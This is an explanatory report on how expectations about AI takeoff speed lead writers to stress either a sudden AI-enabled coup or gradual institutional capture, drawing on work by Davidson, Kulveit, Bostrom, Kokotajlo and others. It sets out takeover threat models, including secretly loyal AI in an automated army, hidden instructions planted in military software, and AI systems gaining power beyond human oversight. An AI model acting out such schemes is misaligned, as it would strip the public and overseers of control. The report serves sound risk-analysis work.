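# How assumptions about the speed of AI progress shape whether accounts of AI power grabs stress sudden seizure or gradual capture

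## What takeoff speed, seizure and capture mean

An AI power grab happens when a few people use artificial intelligence to gain control of a country or a larger part of the world, and nobody else can hold them in check. Rulers have so far depended on many people, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who carry out policy. AI that could do this work would weaken that dependence, and much of the writing on the subject starts from this point. Some writers expect a coup, or something like it, that is over in days, while others expect the public to lose control of ministries, companies and courts so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

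Two works from 2025 give very different accounts of the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that needs no plotters and no sudden leap in what AI can do, and in which power may pass to AI systems themselves instead of to any human group. The two works may disagree about politics, including how states fall, who wants power and what restrains them, or they may disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, with the political differences following from that. Evidence on AI progress should shift attention from one danger to the other if the disagreement is about speed, but it will settle very little if the disagreement is about politics.

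### Seizure and capture

*Seizure* means deliberately taking control of a state or another ruling institution in one act or a short burst of acts. *Capture* means gaining effective control of institutions through many small steps, planned or unplanned, though the institutions may keep their outward forms.

An imaginary republic has an elected president, a parliament and a modern army. In a seizure, the president's chief of staff and two executives at the company that supplies the army's AI have secretly arranged for those systems to obey them. One Sunday night, the army's drones ground the air force, and the phone network stops working for everyone outside the group. By Monday, soldiers who weren't part of the plan have nothing left to command, and the chief of staff is governing by decree.

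In a capture of the same republic, nobody plots to take power. Over fifteen years, the tax office, the welfare agency and the prosecutors hand their casework to the company's AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Parliament starts asking it to draft bills. The civil servants who knew how to do the work retire, and nobody replaces them. Elections still take place on schedule, but each new government finds it can change almost nothing without the company's consent.

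Unlike a capture, a seizure requires a decisive act that somebody intends. The length of time involved defines neither, since plotters may prepare a seizure for years and agencies in a hurry could complete a capture in two or three.

### Capability and its spread

*Capability takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. *Diffusion* is the adoption of AI by firms, governments, armies and households, and it can be faster or slower than capability takeoff. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research helps build better AI faster.

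An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, can happen in a fast or a slow takeoff, though people often treat it as the same thing as a fast one. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a fast and a slow view that both include this feedback loop. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research is enough to drive the loop, and vastly superhuman AI follows within months. On the slow view, the loop starts only once machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI, so progress is more gradual and outsiders see signs of it in factories along the way. Even on the slow view, she writes, the world would become unrecognisable within years.

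An early definition of takeoff did not clearly separate capability from diffusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a post for the Global Priorities Project, measured takeoff from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. In brackets, they gave another possible endpoint, at which AI does almost all economically productive work. A laboratory could reach the first endpoint without anything changing outside it, but the second requires farms, hospitals and ministries to buy AI, trust it and rebuild their routines around it. Treating the two endpoints as one event assumes that diffusion keeps pace with capability.

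In the same post, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff more likely to end in a "highly multipolar" world, one with many actors of comparable strength. They reasoned that commercial developers would probably license copies of their AI and that competitors would have time to catch up, which would preserve something close to the existing balance of power in the short term. They did not say that a fast takeoff would put one group in charge, though readers might infer it from the comparison. Their two reasons depend on different kinds of speed. Whether competitors catch up depends on how quickly capability grows, but licensing is a form of diffusion, and a developer could refuse to license anything even during a ten-year takeoff.

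Before he wrote about coups, Davidson distinguished two kinds of takeoff in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He used "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, and "impact takeoff" for how quickly its effects on the world go from significant to transformative. He expected a fast capabilities takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely, but he thought either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over decades. Or adoption delays might shrink as systems improve, so that the effects arrive faster than the abilities did. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. He also warned that economic signs may appear long after AI has become dangerous, so growth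 statistics might not give early warning of a power grab.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) makes a similar but broader complaint in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He distinguishes four time scales on which people develop and deploy technology, and blames some badly wrong predictions on jumping between them.

### Three meanings of "fast"

"Fast" AI progress can mean a discontinuous jump, continuous but rapid improvement, or rapid adoption. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about power.

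*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Sammy Martin, 2020) defines a discontinuous jump as a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step change in AI's capability or in the rate at which that capability changes. Its clearest example is the nuclear weapon. A fission chain reaction will not occur until many breakthroughs come together, so there was no weak early bomb to give warning. Guns, by contrast, began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions.

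People living through continuous but rapid improvement may not be able to tell it from a sudden jump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. At that constant growth rate, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

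The distinction matters for questions of power because rapid progress may be enough to let one project dominate. Martin argued that a project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, without any discontinuity. He quoted a scenario in which the leading companies stop sharing their discoveries while innovation speeds up everywhere. Midway through, a six-month lead is worth as much as a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, though these figures are guesses. Martin thought a discontinuity would make a decisive strategic advantage almost certain, but that continuous progress would produce one only if something specific, such as one very large research programme, opened a gap.

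Writers on takeoff have added to the confusion by using "slow" to mean smooth. Raemon, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to this usage in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development throughout, so the takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one would. A forecast of "slow" takeoff therefore doesn't imply that policymakers have decades to spare.

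Fast diffusion means rapid adoption, and people can disagree about it while agreeing on everything above. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take much longer to transform the world. Their forecasts for AI itself look as aggressive as anyone's.

Takeoff speed also depends on which period is measured. Davidson's main measure is the number of years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the report, gives his model's median estimate as three years. This isn't directly comparable with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's standard for a slow takeoff, which is years or decades, because Davidson's period ends roughly where theirs begins, when AI can do every cognitive task a person can. Progress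 after that point could take a week or a decade and still be consistent with his three-year estimate.

### What the world looks like beforehand

The best-known dispute over takeoff goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would transform the world gradually, as industrialisation had, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a far more abrupt change. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later defended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology a little earlier, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already have enormous effects. Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that a precursor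 with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He expected regulation and institutional delay to keep intermediate AI from noticeably raising output, and growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. Christiano observed that the two sides disagreed mainly about the world before superintelligent AI arrives, and much less about what happens afterwards.

That observation carries over to power grabs. If Christiano is right, very powerful AI arrives in a society that weaker AI has already upset, and governments will have had some years to respond and to hand over their work to AI. On Yudkowsky's picture, the first people to control such a system, if anyone can control it, would face an army and a parliament that had barely begun to adapt. The invented republic is therefore open to capture if Christiano is right and to seizure if Yudkowsky is. This difference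 follows from the speed of progress alone, without any assumptions about ambition, law or the loyalty of soldiers.

The vocabulary of the dispute also favours linking fast takeoff to concentrated power. Christiano introduced fast takeoff as "a breakthrough within a small group", in contrast to a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. Anyone who uses the term this way assumes, before giving a reason, that fast progress will be confined to a few people. Alexander's summary makes the link explicit. Under a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI to take off controls the whole process, whereas under a slow one, ordinary political and economic competition mostly decides the outcome, apart from the influence of a few giants such as the American and Chinese governments.

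### The claim and two ways to read it

This report examines the claim that expecting jumps in capability leads authors to stress seizure, and that expecting slow diffusion leads them to stress capture.

Both parts seem plausible at first. Concentration of power was one of Davidson's reasons for caring about takeoff speed, since a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to hand over their work piece by piece, with no single step alarming enough to provoke resistance. But the first belief is about capability and the second is about diffusion, so a person can hold both. They might expect AI to leap ahead inside two or three laboratories while most ministries take twenty years to make proper use of it. The claim implies that such a person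 should stress both dangers, but it doesn't specify which should come first.

Each part can also be a causal claim about authors or a logical claim about arguments. The causal claim is that these authors would have written about a different danger if they had held different views on speed. Their careers offer a little support. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) introduced Davidson's work as focused on takeoff speeds and, more recently, on the threat of people using AI to stage a coup. Before *Gradual Disempowerment*, its first author, Jan Kulveit, wrote *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on how much depends on whether one expects AI to develop smoothly or in discrete steps. Two careers are weak evidence, since people who spend a long time thinking about advanced AI tend to write about takeoff whatever else they believe. Kulveit also noted in that post that assumptions about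 continuity in one dimension need not go with the same assumptions in another.

Read as a point about logic, the claim that speed assumptions shape these accounts means that the argument for seizure, or for capture, fails without a certain belief about speed. A *speed assumption* is a belief about capability takeoff or diffusion that an account's conclusion needs, whether or not the account states it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described a popular argument that has one. In this argument, jumps in technology are very rare, so growth will be continuous and will spread among many projects through trade and theft. Rivals will then be only slightly behind the frontrunner and can form coalitions against it, so no project gains a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo went on to dispute this. The step from "continuous" to "only slightly behind" holds if the growth curve is shallow, but it may fail if the curve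 is steep. Readers can check that step without knowing anything about the people who reason this way.

The causal and logical readings can give different answers. An author may have started worrying about coups because they believed in fast takeoff, then made an argument that doesn't depend on it. Emphasis is also an unreliable guide to belief. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to focus on fast takeoffs because so little other work would get done in time if one happened, and they called this a hedge. An author who applied the same reasoning to power grabs could write only about seizure while thinking capture more likely.

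## How a fast capability jump makes a one-time seizure possible

A warning that fast takeoff could lead to a seizure of power needs an argument connecting the speed of progress to control by a few people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the core of one in 2014, when he asked whether an AI project might emerge from an intelligence explosion with a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the world. He compared the length of a takeoff with the gap in time between competing projects. To estimate that gap, he looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The second superpower to build each one trailed the first by between one month and five years.

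A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be over before a typical rival had begun its own. During one lasting decades, several projects would advance side by side, and none might ever get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of intermediate length might or might not leave one project dominant. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. It therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

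Bostrom's argument is about projects, and a project may have thousands of staff and answer to a government. A seizure by a small group requires a longer series of steps, any of which could fail. AI takes over AI research, which speeds up progress and widens the capability gap between the leader and its rivals. A few insiders keep the best systems to themselves, which creates an access gap between them and everyone else. For a while neither rivals nor overseers can respond, and the insiders use that time to turn their advantage into control.

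### Automated research and faster progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the early steps in detail. Its authors include Davidson, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

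Automating AI research might matter so much because it could greatly enlarge a company's research workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. This estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

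A larger workforce may still not speed up progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number called the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to bring the next one sooner. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else limited progress, it would reach ten times its present pace in about a year and a half.

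Those estimates are shaky, and for two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1. The data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they must. Training adds further delay, since a large run can take three months or more and the takeoff is supposed to be over within months, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training ends.

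### How speed widens a lead

When two projects follow the same path, the gap between them is the progress the leader has made since it was where the follower is now. Let efficiency, meaning the AI performance a project gets from a given amount of computing, grow by a factor of r in a normal year. Let s be how many times faster than normal progress is running, and L the lead in years. The leader has then made sL normal years' worth of progress since it was at the follower's level, so it is ahead by a factor of

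r^(sL).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate how quickly algorithms improve. Citing that work, Chan and colleagues say that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which is slightly more than a sixfold gain each year.

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.4 times as efficient as the follower. If progress were ten times as fast, those six months would bring five years of gains, and the leader would be about 7,800 times as efficient. This arithmetic underlies Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that in a rapid explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But a one-month lead at the faster pace would make the leader only about 4.5 times as efficient, so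 even a very fast takeoff may leave nobody far ahead in a close race.

The larger figure also requires the leader to have kept up ten times the normal pace for the whole six months. In Chan and colleagues' model, the pace builds gradually. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is only about 40 times as efficient as the rival when it first reaches the tenfold pace, and the rival is already moving at more than twice the normal pace.

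Efficiency also isn't the same as power. A project with 7,800 times the efficiency could run 7,800 times as many copies of a given system on the same chips, or train a much better one. But it would have no more soldiers, drones or electricity than before, and a rival with more chips could make up some of the difference. Christiano made a related point in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One estimate there was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

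Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can control a small but crucial part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That answers Christiano's calculation, but the project would then have to take something that other people already own and guard. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources. He worried more about a sudden change in which assets are valuable. If AI research capacity quickly went from a minor asset to the most important one, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% by value. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

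It is also unknown how large a gap must be to give decisive power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI advancing through a series of capability levels. A very advanced system might overwhelm opponents equipped with today's AI but still fail against opponents one level behind it. An enormous efficiency advantage therefore doesn't show that the leader would win a conflict.

### Whether the lead lasts

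The formula assumes that a lead stays the same number of months when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo first argued that a lead could survive the speedup, but later found a serious mistake in his reasoning.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that even a slower takeoff might let one project dominate. Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

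Kokotajlo thought an AI company could plausibly keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up a hundredfold along with the technology, and investors might support a company for years while it kept its discoveries to itself. Britain had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought one AI project would be much less leaky than a whole economy. Even in Christiano's slower future, he saw a 30% or higher chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

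*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws its author's earlier central argument, which confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate along a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, like a lead in ideas, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. If 90% of the discoveries the leading project uses are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

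With Kokotajlo's correction, the formula implies that if everyone speeds up tenfold while the leader's stock of secret ideas stays the same size, the leader's six-month lead shrinks to about 18 days and its efficiency advantage stays at 2.4. Faster progress widens the gap only if the leader keeps the additional progress to itself. That could well happen if a company's own AI systems do the research on its own computers, so the argument is much stronger for a software-driven explosion inside one laboratory than for a general acceleration across the industry. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation producing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

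Rivals can narrow a secretive developer's lead through imitation or theft. Bostrom (2017) suggested that the nearest follower might be a couple of years behind if developers shared little, a few months behind if they shared a lot, and level with the leader if they shared everything. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a well-resourced rival could catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the rival had the skill to use and improve the model.

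A rival that steals the leader's model gets only the version that existed that day. By the same arithmetic, at ten times the normal pace, a month-old copy would be about 4.5 times less efficient than the leader's current system. One theft would remove most of a six-month lead, but the rival would have to keep stealing to stay close. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

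### Who holds the advantage inside the project

Even a very large lead puts a company or a country ahead, and most of the people in it may have no say over how the technology is used. KatjaGrace remarked that the United States might have dominated the world with the first atomic bombs, but that any small group involved in making them would have struggled to do so. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its scientists worked for an army that answered to an elected government.

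A small group therefore needs better access to AI than the people who could restrain it, as well as a lead over other projects. In his interview with Filan, Davidson described the advantage a head of state would have if he controlled very powerful AI and denied anything comparable to the courts, legislators and opponents trying to restrain him. AI could also replace officials and soldiers who might refuse to help him.

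Fast progress widens this access gap even if nobody plans it, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. With a three-month delay before release, a company's staff have AI about 1.6 times as efficient as the public's if progress continues at the normal pace, and about 90 times as efficient if progress is ten times as fast. At the faster pace, a delay for routine testing could leave outsiders far behind. Chan and colleagues warn that much of the automation could happen inside companies without outsiders seeing it.

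The plotters must also have better access to AI than their own colleagues. If every engineer on the project can use the best system, some may use it to detect the plot, but the plotters would have to explain any restriction on access. Bostrom noted that conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can push aside the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. Obedient AI would reduce the number of people a plot needs, but the few still involved would have to trust each other.

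Governments could also narrow the gap deliberately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between their branches, and that citizens' groups get timely access to systems that can expose abuses. These arrangements would have to be in place early, because a legislature that spent a year negotiating for access would miss all of a six-month burst of progress.

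### How long the advantage lasts

An explosion can't accelerate forever, because AI progress must eventually reach physical and computational limits. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, runs at ten times the normal pace for six months, and then returns to the normal pace. The follower does the same six months later. If efficiency grows sixfold in a normal year, the leader's advantage rises and falls as follows.

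| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's efficiency compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | about 140 times |
| 6 | about 7,800 times |
| 9 | about 140 times |
| 12 | 2.4 times |

A longer burst would keep the advantage at its peak until the burst ended, and the follower would then need the same six months to catch up. A leader that means to use its advantage to take power has to act before the gap closes. This favours one decisive act, because a group that took small steps would soon face rivals with equally good AI. The leader needs the advantage only for as long as the coup takes, and afterwards it can use the powers of the state to stop the follower.

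Scott Alexander draws a similar conclusion from nuclear weapons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, his comments on a scenario he helped write. If America has the bomb and knows that Russia will have one next year, it can attack now or give up its advantage and live through the Cold War. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack. America was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't attack Russia, so a short-lived advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

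It is also unclear how large America's advantage was. One participant in the discussion led by KatjaGrace pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it. Bostrom attributed American restraint partly to the enormous harm a nuclear war would do. He expected a country with a much larger technological lead to find an attack more tempting, since it might be able to disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

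Overseers would also have less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster while people think and meet at their usual speed. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Courts and parliaments work even more slowly. If a judge took two months to hear a case against an AI company, the company's AI would make 20 months' worth of progress in that time.

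Overseers might have more time than this suggests. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give governments a warning. Defenders could also use AI, and in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity their work might speed up along with the attackers'. But this helps only as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'.

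Foreign rivals may act before they are overtaken. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers the nuclear example from the side of Russia, which hears that America will have the bomb next year and must either surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. Chan and colleagues also expect the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power, which might lead a state to attack a project that was never close to dominating anyone.

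Pre-emption could stop the leading project, but it makes a sudden confrontation more likely. It is also mainly an option for states that can see the leader's progress and interrupt it. A parliament whose own security service is working with the plotters may be able to do neither, so pre-emption is a bigger obstacle to a bid for world domination than to a coup at home.

### Turning the advantage into control

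Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power as one of the three main dangers of an intelligence explosion. They argue that checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. In their account, a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. They add that, in the longer run, automating a state's main functions would reduce the human cooperation needed to seize or consolidate power.

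MacAskill and Moorhouse describe more ways to gain control. Plotters might take over an automated army by hacking it or by having insiders hide instructions in its software, and a company at the technological frontier might build its own army. MacAskill and Moorhouse also show how growth could concentrate wealth. If economies follow the same accelerating growth curve, a country that starts slightly ahead becomes larger and larger relative to the one behind it. In their toy example, the leader's economy grows from about 20 times the follower's to about 150 times, although its lead in time never changes. The same formula describes the efficiency gap, but output is much closer to power than efficiency is.

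But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that power plants and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. Their fastest example, Tesla's Shanghai factory, took ten months. They think industrial output might eventually double in months, but they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In the example with a six-month lead, the advantage appears and disappears within a year. A company that started building a robot army when its AI pulled ahead would probably still be building it when its rivals caught up.

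Plotters in a hurry would therefore have to rely on things that already exist, such as an army's drones, a telephone network, or officials open to persuasion. This makes the argument depend on how widely AI has been adopted as well as how capable it is. However good the software is, it can't give plotters control of an army whose weapons still need human crews. The plotters in the invented republic succeeded in one night because the army had already bought the AI.

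The Spanish conquests in the Americas came up in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter as a case of a few hundred men with better technology defeating empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish also relied on disease, hostages and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could find allies too, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. The example supports the idea that a small group can win without outproducing its opponents, but disease and allies make it hard to tell how much technology contributed.

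A domestic coup may need far less than a decisive advantage over the world. Davidson told Filan about Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will go along with whoever seems to have won. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting the claim. Davidson thinks the same could happen with an automated army. If 10% of its systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that 10% could be enough to carry out a coup.

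Singh's account also explains how a temporary advantage could produce lasting control. Once everyone believes that the new rulers have won, officials and businesses have reason to cooperate with them, and they still have that reason when a rival company catches up six months later.

An intelligence explosion could also help people gain power gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect leading companies or countries to buy up scarce minerals and good sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, and influence regulations in their own favour. None of this requires a coup, and a company could keep doing these things for years after losing its technical lead.

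## How slow spread through institutions makes gradual capture possible

Gradual capture begins when governments, companies and armies stop needing most people. It can happen without anyone holding a large advantage over everyone else, which the people behind a seizure need at least briefly.

States and markets serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. A ministry needs clerks, a shop needs customers with wages to spend, and even a dictator needs police officers, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

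AI could gradually remove the protection people have because institutions need their cooperation. As AI takes over human work one task at a time, each institution needs fewer people, and those it no longer needs can't change its behaviour by refusing to cooperate. They still have votes and legal rights, but less power to defend them. The people who own or direct the AI gain influence without having to defeat anyone.

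Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. If it does, the AI systems themselves would gain much of that influence instead. A small group would end up in control only if some people kept directing the AI.

### Work and the power to strike

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people can influence what companies produce by spending money, which they have mainly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving much less other work for them to move into.

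*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and the economy, describes how this might happen inside a large company. In its example, an AI system released in 2030 works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most companies don't dismiss anyone at first, but they recruit fewer graduates. When better systems arrive, they stop recruiting at the lowest level, and a recession or a bad quarter later gives them a reason to lay off the remaining junior staff. The same then happens to the layers above, until a few executives direct a large number of AI systems. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow this down, and physical work to follow later because robotics is less advanced.

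A strike works by stopping production. If AI does most of a company's work, the remaining employees can stop production only if they do something essential, and the company has a strong reason to automate that next. Their position may look strong for a while. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Workers might therefore have little reason to resist while they still can, because they are well paid.

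Money would also buy more talent. Drago and Laine point out that rich investors now have to find talented people and persuade them to cooperate, and some of the best won't do so at any price. With AI, anyone with enough money could hire as many copies of an equally talented system as they wanted. Drago and Laine conclude that people who already have capital when AI replaces labour will keep their advantage permanently. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning or controlling the AI may therefore matter much more than wealth in general.

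Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will make some people extremely rich, perhaps a whole sector instead of one person or company. She expects wealth to help determine who ends up most powerful, because people can use it to gain other kinds of power. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry did this for decades, spending its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes.

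### Taxes, officials and soldiers

Governments have relied on their citizens for taxes, administrative work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive. Governments that needed educated workers built schools, and those that needed motivated soldiers had reason to extend political rights. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay posted on LessWrong, draws on a similar theory by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in which democracy is a bargain between workers and the owners of capital. On that theory, owners would have less reason to keep the bargain once they no longer needed workers' labour.

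Drago and Laine base their fiscal argument on the "resource curse", which is that countries with plenty of oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. One reason is that a government living on oil money, known as a rentier state, gains little by educating its people or helping them start businesses. The intelligence curse is the same loss of incentive in governments and companies that get their income from AI. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. For example, a state that no longer taxes wages has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

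The record of the resource curse is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats build welfare states when revolt is a credible threat, as it was in Oman.

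Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still a democracy with excellent public services, but it already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before anyone found the oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This weakens the analogy, since many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are already democracies.

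Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. The threat of revolt that helped people in Oman may not work against a state whose AI can detect most plots and whose drones can put down an uprising.

An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need too. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. AI systems won't refuse orders out of conviction or build a rival power base if their owners can control them. Plotters would value this obedience, but a government could acquire it without a plot, as a side effect of replacing its clerks to save money.

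### A state that comes to depend on AI firms

Suppose the invented republic gets 5% of its revenue from AI firms today and 60% in fifteen years. The table's figures are also invented. "Households" means taxes on wages and spending. The remaining 15% of revenue comes from other sources throughout the period.

| | Start | Year 8 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI firms | 5% | 30% | 60% |
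| Revenue from households | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Loss if half of household taxes stop | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Loss if AI firms move half their business abroad | 2.5% | 15% | 30% |

For comparison, all corporate taxes together supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine put oil's share of revenue at about 75% in Saudi Arabia. The republic reaches Norway's level of dependence in year 8 and is well on the way to Saudi Arabia's by year 15.

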